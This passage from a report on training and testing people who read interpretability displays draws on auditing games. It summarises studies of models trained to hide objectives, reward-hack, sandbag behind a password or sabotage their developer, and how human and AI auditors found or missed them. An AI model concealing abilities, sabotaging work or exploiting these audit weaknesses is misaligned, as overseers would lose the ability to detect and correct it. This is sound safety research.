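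The same question arises when security screeners switch to a new display. *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* randomly assigned 80 certified airport screeners to single or moving X-ray images of bags, with laptops either inside or outside the bag. This design can show which display works better for trained staff, but measuring how much their experience with ordinary images helped them read moving ones would require a comparison group without that experience.

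### What the tools have in common

Four reviewing skills could carry over from one tool to another: finding a pattern, reading a scale, designing a comparison that distinguishes between competing interpretations, and limiting causal claims. Each takes a different form depending on the display.

To find a pattern, a reader first has to decide which parts belong together. *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms* found that spectrograms, which are pictures of the frequencies in speech, are hard to read partly because of visual segmentation (how the eye divides the picture into parts) and partly because of how noticeable the important cues are. A feature dashboard already separates the excerpts and highlights a token in each, so the reader has less of this to do. In an attribution graph, the reader has to decide which of many nodes form a meaningful group, and practice with dashboards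 may not help with that step.

Habits learned on one tool are most likely to mislead readers about the scales in another. A darker cell in the PatchLens grid means that the model gives the displayed word a higher probability, whereas a darker word in an interface from *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) means that a feature is more active there. The latter interface also gives each feature a machine-written description, a score for that description and a figure for the feature's contribution to the verdict. A feature with a high-scoring description may contribute almost nothing, so readers have to distinguish the two numbers even within this one tool.

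Reviewers may have to interpret the numbers on an attribution graph in yet another way. A common method estimates a feature's influence by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes near that activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 4, and the output rises by only 0.1 for each further unit. The estimate is 0.4. But if the output climbed steeply as the feature rose from 0 to 2, removing the feature could lower the output by 3. A feature with a small score can therefore still be important. Because these estimates can be wrong, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats large scores as a shortlist to check by patching or removing the features.

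In every tool, a reviewer makes a contrast by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same, but the practical details differ. On the dashboard that the PhD students used, copying an excerpt into the test box could produce different activations, because words outside the excerpt had affected the original ones. The reviewer therefore has to make the change in the full text. Activation patching needs two prompts that differ as little as possible and each lead to a single predictable token.

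The following comparison is an inference from what each display contains, not a result from any trial.

| Pair of tools | What a reader could probably reuse | What the reader would have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Feature dashboard and attribution graph | Interpreting features, which are also nodes in the graph; editing text to test a reading | Grouping nodes, reading estimates of influence, allowing for pruning |
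| Feature dashboard and logit lens | Changing one part of a text at a time; not treating what is visible as a cause | Layers and positions; probability in place of activation strength |
| Feature dashboard and generated description | Looking for a theme that recurs across excerpts or neighbouring tokens | Judging false statements without a scale of strength |
| Logit lens and attribution graph | Remembering that the display covers one prompt; comparing similar prompts | Features in place of words; influence in place of probability |
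| Logit lens and generated description | Knowing that the model may not use what is readable in an activation | Checking claims in prose in place of ranked words |
| Attribution graph and generated description | Altering the prompt to test a reading; intervening before making a causal claim | Nearly everything about the display itself |

If shared elements determine transfer, practice with dashboards should help most with attribution graphs. Both displays consist of features, so the material stays the same and the task changes, a kind of change that the fingerprint experts coped with. Moving from a dashboard to a logit lens changes the material as well. Transfer should be weakest between attribution graphs and generated descriptions, which share almost no visual elements.

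Designing contrasts and limiting causal claims could be worth teaching once for all tools, but a reader who has learned not to infer causes from a logit lens might still accept a generated description that says the model is "planning" something, because the causal claim is already written out in fluent English. Practising the rule on at least two tools would probably help, since Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a tool through one concrete example may limit what people can do with new cases. However, when the PatchLens pilot taught the logit lens and patching together, several learners did not retain the difference between them.

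### An experiment that would settle the question

A crossover trial could measure transfer directly by teaching people two tools in different orders. Feature dashboards and attribution graphs would be a good first pair, because if practice doesn't transfer between them, it is unlikely to transfer between tools with less in common.

Researchers would randomly assign beginners to three groups. One would practise on dashboards, with feedback, and another on graphs. The third, a control group, would spend the same time on general lessons about language models, since people might improve just by learning what a token or a layer is. Everyone would then take a test on both tools. In a second round, the two practice groups would swap tools, and half the control group would start on each tool. Everyone would then take another test on the tool they had just learned.

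Researchers want to measure the lasting effect of the first course, whereas in a drug trial with this design they would wait for the first drug to wear off before giving the second. The first round gives the cleanest estimate of transfer, and the second shows whether knowing one tool helps people learn the other faster.

For each test case, researchers would train a small model with a known fault and an otherwise identical model without it. The fault might be that the model changes its answer whenever a prompt contains a numbered list. Each person would judge 40 saved displays per tool in the first round, half from faulty models, and 40 new ones in the second. No one would see the same fault twice, so the trial would need about 120 faults, plus others for practice. Creating the faults would probably be the main expense.

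Some precautions would keep the tools from distorting the result:

- Each fault would appear as a dashboard for some people and as a graph for others, so that neither tool got the easier cases.
- Researchers would confirm beforehand that the evidence for each fault is visible in both displays.
- They would plant faults by several training methods, because in auditing exercises the value of some tools has varied with how the audited model was trained.

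For each display, people would give the probability that the model has the fault, so researchers could calculate both d-prime and calibration. Shorter questions would cover the four components separately. For example, people would say what a shade or number means, choose which of two edits separates two readings, and pick the conclusion that the display supports. For that last task, the correct answer would sometimes be "it doesn't show this." A few questions would be designed so that people who applied habits from the other tool would get them wrong.

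The main result would be the gain on the unpractised tool as a share of the gain from practising it directly. For graphs, using average d-prime on the graph test:

transfer = (dashboard group − control group) / (graph group − control group)

If the control group scored 0.5, the dashboard group 0.9 and the graph group 1.3, transfer would be 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%. A negative value would mean that practice with dashboards had made people worse at reading graphs.

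The spread of scores in Growns and colleagues' study gives a rough basis for the sample size, because their tests also had 40 items, half of each kind. The standard deviation of d-prime was around 0.65 in many of their groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, while allowing for one comparison in each direction:

people per group = 2 × (2.24 + 0.84)² × (0.65 / 0.3)² ≈ 90

The three groups would total 270 people, or roughly 340 recruits if a fifth drop out. The difference between two groups would be uncertain by about 0.19 either way, so a result near zero would rule out all but small amounts of transfer. In the example above, the 95% interval around 50% would run from about 30% to 70%. A fourth group of 90 could alternate between the tools for the same total time, to test whether anything like double training works with complex displays.

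Professional reviewers are too scarce to fill such a trial. Growns and colleagues wanted 50 examiners from each of three specialties but recruited 13, 42 and 30. A smaller number of working reviewers could take the same tests without the courses. If those who knew only dashboards read graphs no better than the control group, that would suggest even long experience with one tool doesn't replace training on the next.

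## Auditing exercises in which the right answer is known

A test on saved displays shows whether a person can read one page of output. An auditor also has to choose what to examine, decide which results to believe and combine them into a verdict on the whole model. Auditing games test all of these skills together. One team trains a model to plant a hidden property in it, such as a secret objective, and another team has to find it.

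Researchers mostly use these games to evaluate tools. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a tool should be measured by how much it improves an auditor's success over working without it. A game could also measure auditors by keeping the tools fixed and varying the people, but none of the games in this section did so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early auditing game from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). The builders trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four blinded teams detected it. People can therefore find a hidden objective, but the result doesn't show how much their skill mattered compared with the tools and information they had. The game also included no models without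 a hidden objective, so it could not measure false alarms.

### A game with innocent models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added innocent models to the game, meaning models that were not sandbagging. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities by doing worse on a test than it could. The builders trained some models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, so they could prove the ability was still there. They also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the auditors.

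After a practice game with five simple models, the auditors received five harder ones. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
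|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated a much smaller model on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. This is weak evidence that they were worse than chance, since someone who flipped a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time and at most two right half the time.

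The probabilities are also a poor guide to what the auditors believed. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every other model, and a referee had to find their evidence clear enough. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors probably exaggerated to improve their chances of winning. A game meant to measure calibration would need a rule that rewards honest answers, such as a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (0 or 1). Under that rule, answering 50% for every model would give an average penalty of 0.25, whereas the auditors' first-phase answers would have given 0.63.

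The auditors had done much better in the practice game. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and cleared the three models that weren't sandbagging. Only one person was on the auditing team in both games, which could explain some of the decline, but the more important reason is probably that the builders had made only a token effort in the practice game.

### How the auditors went wrong

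Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors had the unmodified model as a trusted reference, yet they estimated a 95% probability that Yew was sandbagging. They observed its behaviour correctly, but they thought it was a larger model and expected it to do better, so ordinary failings, such as repeating commands that had already failed, looked deliberate.

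An AI agent that analysed transcripts for the auditors made a similar mistake with Baobab, treating a harmless score as suspicious. Baobab had scored 49.9% on a set of difficult science questions, and the agent suggested that the model might have aimed for a score near half to look neither weak nor strong.

The auditors based most of their first-phase verdicts on trying different prompts. They reasoned that if an irrelevant instruction, such as a Bible verse, raised a model's score, the model might have been deliberately underperforming. But irrelevant prompts also raised the scores of models that weren't, sometimes by more than they raised Cedar's. The prompts that raised scores varied among these models, so comparisons with the trusted reference were misleading.

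The best first-phase evidence came from probes, simple classifiers that rated activations as honest or deceptive. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and more consistently so than any other model's. The auditors noticed this but did not trust the probes enough to act on it. They wrote that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

The auditors had some good reasons to distrust the probes. Double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the auditors could not cleanly remove that effect. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set. The auditors also checked each probe by instructing the model to underperform and seeing whether its deception score rose. They rightly ignored Oak's probe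 after it failed this check.

Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards that looking more closely at which tokens set off the probes could have made the auditors more confident in some of them, though probably not certain. Reviewers of a feature dashboard also need to check exactly where a feature activates, so a course might be able to teach this habit for both tools.

In the second phase, the auditors trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and its accuracy rose so much that they changed their verdict. They ran out of time before trying this with Oak on the hacking challenges, where the researchers later found that such training raised accuracy by about 35 percentage points. The auditors therefore missed Oak partly because they did not run the most useful test in time. A score from a timed audit depends on how people set priorities as well as how accurately they read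 results.

### Why success after the game counts for little

Once the auditors knew the answers, the two teams worked together on methods the auditors had not tried, including sparse autoencoders. They found a feature with the machine-written label "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, this feature was more active during tests than in ordinary chat. The contrast was clearest when they compared Cedar with its unlocked version and the original model it came from, neither of which the auditors could access during the game. The feature was also not among Cedar's most active ones, so an auditor reading a list of those would have missed it.

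Models that are not sandbagging can also have features that look suspicious. The original model's most active feature on the tests had a label about refusing an unethical request, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that auditors who saw this feature in a model under investigation might have taken it as a sign of sandbagging.

A simple calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an auditor reads the labels of 20 features per model, and each feature in an innocent model has a 5% chance of sounding suspicious. If those chances are independent, 64% of innocent models will have at least one suspicious feature:

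1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

People who already know which models are sandbagging tend not to look for equally suspicious features in the others. Taylor and colleagues ran this analysis on the two sandbagging models and their original model, but not on the three models in the game that were not sandbagging, so their results could not show how many false alarms the method would have caused. They remained divided over whether sparse autoencoders would have helped. To find out, researchers would have to give the same feature lists to new auditors who did not know the answers.

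### One experienced auditor and an AI agent

Anthropic has cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used a blind game to test whether such an audit would work. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two innocent versions. An AI agent called Petri then ran the models through many different scenarios, using settings that produce about 2,100 transcripts.

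A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores and summaries for individual transcripts were almost always right about the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts. For example, if scores ran from 1 to 10 and a model committed blatant sabotage in 1% of its transcripts, those transcripts would raise its average by at most 0.09. The researcher found the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. One useful list ranked transcripts by how bizarre the model's behaviour was, a measure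 not designed specifically to detect sabotage.

He also handled a false lead well. One innocent model, acting as a monitor, had given a clearly false report. He could not find other clear examples of sabotage by that model, so he kept his estimate below 50%.

This game was easier than the one by Taylor and colleagues because the builders had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and the models sometimes stated their intentions in their written reasoning. The evidence consisted of transcripts of the models' actions and included no interpretability output. The result supports having a person read the most suspicious cases instead of relying on averages, but it doesn't show how much this person's experience mattered. A novice given the same ranked transcripts might have done as well, but Treutlein and colleagues did not test this.

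### Good evidence that AI investigators did not use

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat, because auditors are scarce and cannot play again once they know the answers, whereas AI investigators can start afresh every time. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that one such agent had found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Sheshadri and colleagues then built a larger set of 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattering the user and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

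The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and most versions of the investigator had one additional tool. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
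| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text, which may reveal information that its replies as an assistant would not. Honesty steering alters the model's activations to push it towards honest answers. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, though sparse autoencoders helped in particular cases, such as raising successful attempts from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 for one model biased against AI regulation.

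Some tools revealed useful evidence, but the investigator did not use it to reach a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The investigator made too little use of some tools. When it had to write its own openings for text completion, it didn't use the tool at all in two-thirds of its attempts, and it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. When it could choose the first words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

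**Noise taken for signal.** Models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false admissions. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. In half of the attempts with summaries, the investigators used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, and so missed behaviours that ordinary conversation would have revealed.

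The investigator sometimes had relevant evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just produced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. In response, the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked for cheating on tests. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for excessive agreement with the user.

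Nobody has tested whether the same three reasons explain people's failures. The human auditors in the sandbagging game also neglected a useful tool and followed false leads, but they had better reasons for ignoring the probes than the investigator had for ignoring text completion. People might be better than the investigator at forming hypotheses, or worse at reading hundreds of similar outputs.

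A test could show whether reviewers have trouble deciding when to use the tool, recognising noise in its outputs, or forming hypotheses from them. It would give four groups different amounts of help on similar planted cases. The first group would have the tool and decide for themselves when to use it. The second would receive a set of its outputs, some of them irrelevant. The third would see only the relevant outputs and write their own explanation of them, and the fourth would choose the best explanation of those outputs from a list. If reviewers chose well from the list but wrote poor explanations of their own, they would need more practice at forming hypotheses. If they did well with the relevant outputs but badly with the mixed set, they would need practice at recognising noise.

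### Published explanations as an answer key

A trainer who lacks the resources to build models might use published research as the answer key instead. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this to evaluate an AI agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They took six published circuit analyses and had the agent use tools such as the logit lens and activation patching to work out what each component did. They compared its answers with the experts' explanations.

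Some disagreements came from problems in the published explanations. In one circuit, researchers had labelled an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in a text) as a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not show this consistently. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples from a large general text collection and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may fit better on the kind of sentence the original researchers studied, but a reader could not learn from it how often the pattern fails. In another circuit, several components did not consistently behave as the published description of their group implied.

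Haklay and colleagues also measured how well each set of explanations grouped similar components. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On this measure, the experts' groupings beat the agent's average on all five tasks tested, though only narrowly on two, so the results above don't show that the agent was generally better than the experts.

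The agent may also have known some of the answers already. Its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the components of one well-known circuit and their functions without running any experiments. Its accuracy on that circuit fell when the researchers heavily scrambled the experimental results, so it was not relying on memory alone. Trainers face the same problem with human reviewers, because anyone who has read the original paper can give the expected answer without interpreting anything.

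Marking against a published explanation can therefore penalise a careful reviewer. A reviewer who wrote that the head "attends to the previous token in fewer than half of the general texts tested" would be more accurate than the published label but might lose marks for disagreeing with it. Haklay and colleagues' findings suggest that trainers should repeat the key experiments on new text before using such an explanation for marking.

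Planted cases have a milder version of this problem. The builders know what they added but not everything that was there before. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have kept odd behaviours from the original model, so an auditor could find a real problem and get no credit because it wasn't the planted one. Someone should check unexpected findings against the original model before counting them as errors.

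### What a game can show about reviewer skill

An auditor's score depends heavily on how the builders trained the models. In AuditBench, the investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The builders used different methods to train the same 14 behaviours into both kinds. An organisation that changed how it trained its test models from one year to the next could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become much better or worse.

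It is also unclear whether planted properties are easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave clear traces inside a model, whereas a problem that arose during ordinary training could be more diffuse. But builders can also make models unusually hard to audit. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to sandbag without reasoning about it, so auditors had no written plan to find. A model that sandbagged naturally might have to work out in writing when to underperform. *Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool's measured benefit carries over to natural behaviours, and it is just as unclear whether a reviewer's score does.

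None of these games randomly assigned people to different kinds of training. They also changed people's access or the models' difficulty without holding everything else constant. For example, Taylor and colleagues' auditors did better in the second phase, but by then they could train the models and had already spent 160 person-hours studying them, so their improvement can't be credited to greater skill.

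A trial of reviewer training would need far more models than these games used. Suppose untrained auditors classify 70% of models correctly and a course raises this to 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, treating each verdict as independent:

verdicts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.15² ≈ 118

The final sandbagging game took 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, 118 verdicts would take each group about 5,700 person-hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. The researcher in Treutlein and colleagues' game spent at most 24 minutes on each model, so 118 verdicts would take about 47 hours. The shorter format is much more practical for comparing trained and untrained auditors, if many people take part and the models vary. The models must also be kept secret. Taylor and colleagues released theirs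 along with the answers, which lets other researchers study them but makes them unsuitable for testing anyone who has read the paper.

The shorter format is quick because an AI agent gathers the evidence beforehand. It can therefore test how people read evidence and reach a verdict, but it is a much weaker test of whether they would have chosen the right experiments themselves. Auditors who have to choose experiments would still need a full game.

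## How reviewers are taught, qualified and checked at work

Auditors who choose their own experiments need to learn the tools. The main ways to learn interpretability prepare people for research, which involves building and running the tools as well as reading their output. Airports, breast-screening services and forensic laboratories go beyond training and check staff who are already doing the job.

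### Learning the tools by doing research

ARENA, a five-week programme in London that teaches machine learning for AI safety, spends one week on language models and interpretability. The 26 people who finished in June 2026 worked on programming exercises in pairs and could call a teaching assistant through a chat channel. Their interpretability week included sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and activation oracles, and some participants reported that they and others got only about halfway through the material.

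In the exercises from ARENA's *Intro to Superposition and Sparse Autoencoders*, learners rebuild the parts of a feature dashboard and then practise finding features. Writing the code that picks the most strongly activating excerpts should help them remember that the dashboard leaves out the weaker ones. They can check their work immediately against a notebook of solutions, but a match mainly shows that their code works, not that they would read an unfamiliar feature correctly.

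ARENA gives applicants a coding test before admitting them, but relies on participants' own ratings to measure what they have learned. On average, they rated their competence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the programme and about 6.3 afterwards. People who took the half-day course on comparing faces also felt they had improved, although they had not. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that the field lacks people with hands-on research skills, not people who know what is in the notebooks, and recommends replacing the exercises with four one-week research projects. These would give future auditors practice in choosing experiments, but the right answer would usually be unknown.

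In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, with at least an hour afterwards to work out what went wrong. He advises starting with the skills that bring the fastest feedback and leaving slower ones, such as choosing a good research question, for later. He also warns that feeling convinced of a hypothesis doesn't make it true.

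Nanda mentors newcomers through MATS, a full-time programme lasting several months in which participants typically meet an experienced researcher every week and write a paper. A mentor can point out an alternative explanation that a beginner has missed, but may not know the right answer either. Nanda also recommends that beginners experiment on publicly available models that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal or behaviour, which lets learners check their conclusions against what the researchers did.

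Northeastern University (2026) taught a course called Neural Mechanics from January to April. Each team included a computer science student, a doctoral student from another field and a mentor from the university's Bau Lab. Teams studied how language models represent a concept from the doctoral student's field and presented their progress every week.

Some of the classes included exercises that reviewers could also use. In Northeastern University's *Week 1*, students watched a model translate from French to Chinese, using a logit lens tool that required no programming. English words often appear in the middle layers, which suggests that the model translates through English. But the tool's method of converting activations into words might favour English. Students had to design an experiment to distinguish each alternative explanation from the idea that the model translates through English.

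The exercise in Northeastern University's *Week 7* let students check their readings in class. They chose ten puns and used three methods to estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's score for the text being a pun. They then removed the three words with the highest estimates to see whether the score fell. The course materials also advise students to record their predictions before looking at the results, and to have collaborators judge the displays blind.

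Northeastern University's *Week 0* defines success as a rigorous investigation, whether or not the result is positive. That suits a research course, but a good team paper doesn't show how accurately each member reads a display. A separate study of what the students learned may provide better evidence. In a March class recording, Bau Lab (2026) mentions that researchers studying the students would visit the following week to take them through some of the tools.

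People can also practise alone on Neuronpedia, a public website where they can search more than 50 million features and other directions in models' activations. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, visitors can write their own explanation of a feature, vote on other people's, and type in text to see whether it activates the feature. Learners who predict the result before each test can quickly check their prediction against the model's response, but visitors can skip the prediction.

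Neuronpedia began as a game in which players explained neurons and features, and its developer's launch post describes how the automated scoring could mislead them. If the strongest examples are "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best explanation is "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. Players trying to raise their scores would therefore have learned to ignore the context. The developer also wanted to add easy practice puzzles and acknowledged that the game, unlike a word puzzle, had no "right answer". A newer score, *eleuther_fuzz*, uses examples from the whole range of activations, but a language model still judges the explanation.

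| Way of learning | What people do | When they get feedback | What they can check a reading against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Programming exercises in pairs | Within minutes | Published solutions and teaching assistants |
| Nanda's advice and MATS | Short projects, then a paper | Minutes from an experiment, a week from a mentor | Further experiments and a mentor's judgment |
| Neural Mechanics | Class exercises and a team project | In class for exercises, weekly for projects | Interventions, classmates and mentors |
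| Neuronpedia | Explaining and testing features | Within seconds | The feature's activation on new text |

None of the four describes a test in which everyone reads the same unfamiliar displays and someone marks the answers, so an employer can't use them to compare candidates' reading accuracy or set a minimum standard.

### False threats in baggage scans

Airports test their screeners during ordinary work. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing the system that year. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection. QinetiQ, which supplies the images, says on its page *Aviation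 Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that the UK now regulates the use of TIP for cabin baggage.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of whether TIP measures skill. It covers about 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a false threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew that TIP was monitoring them, but not which bags it would alter. When a screener pressed the alarm button, the system immediately showed whether it had inserted a threat. If it had, the screener examined the bag again without the false image; if not, staff inspected the real bag. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message also appears if a screener misses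 a false threat.

One insertion reveals little about a screener, because some false threats are much easier to see than others. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 insertions gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They cite advice that 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but that decisions with consequences for an individual need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. A standard formula, which fitted the airport's data, predicts reliability when a test becomes k times as long:

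new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If 100 insertions give 0.7, a screener would need about 170 to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. At the airport's rate, 100 insertions take roughly 3,400 bags. A busy screener can get through that many, but a reviewer who reads 20 dashboards a day would need about eight months to see 100 planted ones at the same rate. Interpretability teams therefore couldn't judge individual reviewers quickly from planted dashboards alone.

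Scores on TIP also predicted how well screeners did in about 1,190 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This matters more than reliability, because screeners could be consistently good at spotting inserted pictures without being good at finding weapons. Earlier evidence was mixed. Buser and colleagues cite a 2017 study that found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another.

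The system has several weaknesses that a test for reviewers could share:

- **Easy items.** The reliability figure held only when screeners missed more than about a tenth of the false threats. If nearly everyone finds nearly everything, the scores can't separate good screeners from weak ones.
- **Unrealistic items.** In an earlier study, screeners judged that about a third of cabin-baggage images contained visual flaws and looked unrealistic. A screener could learn to notice the flaws instead of the weapon.
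- **No count of false alarms.** This version of TIP scores only hits and misses, so a screener who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. Systems that insert images of whole bags can include harmless ones and count false alarms too.

European rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalize screeners based on their scores. Higher stakes give screeners more reason to learn the signs that an image has been inserted.

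### Test sets for people who read mammograms

The UK's breast-screening programme tests mammogram readers separately instead of hiding test cases in their daily work. Under PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), readers judge sets of 60 difficult cases, usually twice a year. They mark anything suspicious and decide whether they would call the woman back for more tests. They then see how their answers compare with the known results and an expert panel's opinion, and receive a confidential comparison with other readers.

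Because everyone reads the same cases, readers' scores are easy to compare. A set of 60 can also contain far more cancers than 60 ordinary cases would. But readers know they are being tested. *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm Using the Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening Scheme* (Yan Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported results for 552 readers on two of the sets. On average, they detected 90% of the cancers but also flagged about a quarter of the breasts without cancer. In ordinary work, the UK programme calls back only about 4% of women. The test cases were unusually hard, which explains part of the gap, but readers who expect many cancers also have a reason to flag more.

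Test conditions can lower accuracy as well as shift the threshold. *The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared nine radiologists' decisions in the clinic with their decisions in an experiment. The radiologists did better in the clinic, where their decisions affected patients. A test on saved dashboards could likewise underestimate a careful reviewer who tries harder when the result matters. Such a test is better for finding people who need practice than for estimating how many real problems a team misses.

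### Fingerprint examiners and tests they don't notice

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair had a mark like those found at crime scenes and a clear print from a known finger, and the researchers knew which pairs matched. Examiners could call a comparison inconclusive.

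In one study, fingerprint examiners wrongly declared a match for only 0.1% of the non-matching pairs, and only five examiners did so. But they wrongly ruled out 7.5% of the matching pairs, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. This balance suits their job, because a false match could help convict an innocent person. An auditor looking for hidden sabotage would usually accept more false alarms in order to miss less sabotage, so a test for reviewers should set separate limits for false alarms and misses.

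The study also provides some of the best evidence for using a second reader. In its comparison of independent decisions on the same pairs, a second examiner would have caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions. For the decisions to be independent, the second examiner has to work without knowing the first one's answer.

About seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged 25 of the same pairs again. Ulery and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, found that examiners repeated about 89% of their matches and 90% of their exclusions. They repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions and none of their false matches, though there were very few false matches to repeat. Many errors were therefore not fixed habits. A trainer would need to show a reviewer similar items again to tell whether one wrong answer on a dashboard came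 from a misunderstanding or a lapse.

The examiners in these studies knew they were taking part in research, but a laboratory can also test people without their noticing. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, quality staff prepare samples with known answers and submit them as ordinary cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl et al., 2020) reports that analysts in several disciplines completed 901 of these samples between 2015 and 2018 and recognised only 51 as tests. The program took considerable preparation because the samples had to arrive through the same channels and with the same paperwork as real evidence.

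### What European law requires

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people who oversee them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do several things. These include remaining aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, and being able "to correctly interpret" that output, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available.

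The output that Article 14 refers to is the system's own, such as an applicant's score. A chart that explains the score is an aid to interpreting it. Article 14 therefore doesn't directly require anyone to be good at reading feature dashboards, although an overseer who relied on such a chart and misread it could misinterpret the score.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify a course, a number of hours or a pass mark. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

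These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 4 covers AI systems more broadly. Its original version required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Omnibus that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would have replaced this with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage literacy. Neither version would require a company to test how accurately its staff read the output of analysis tools. The adopted wording may differ from the proposal, so an organisation should check it before relying on either version.

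### A proposed seeded test for dashboard reviewers

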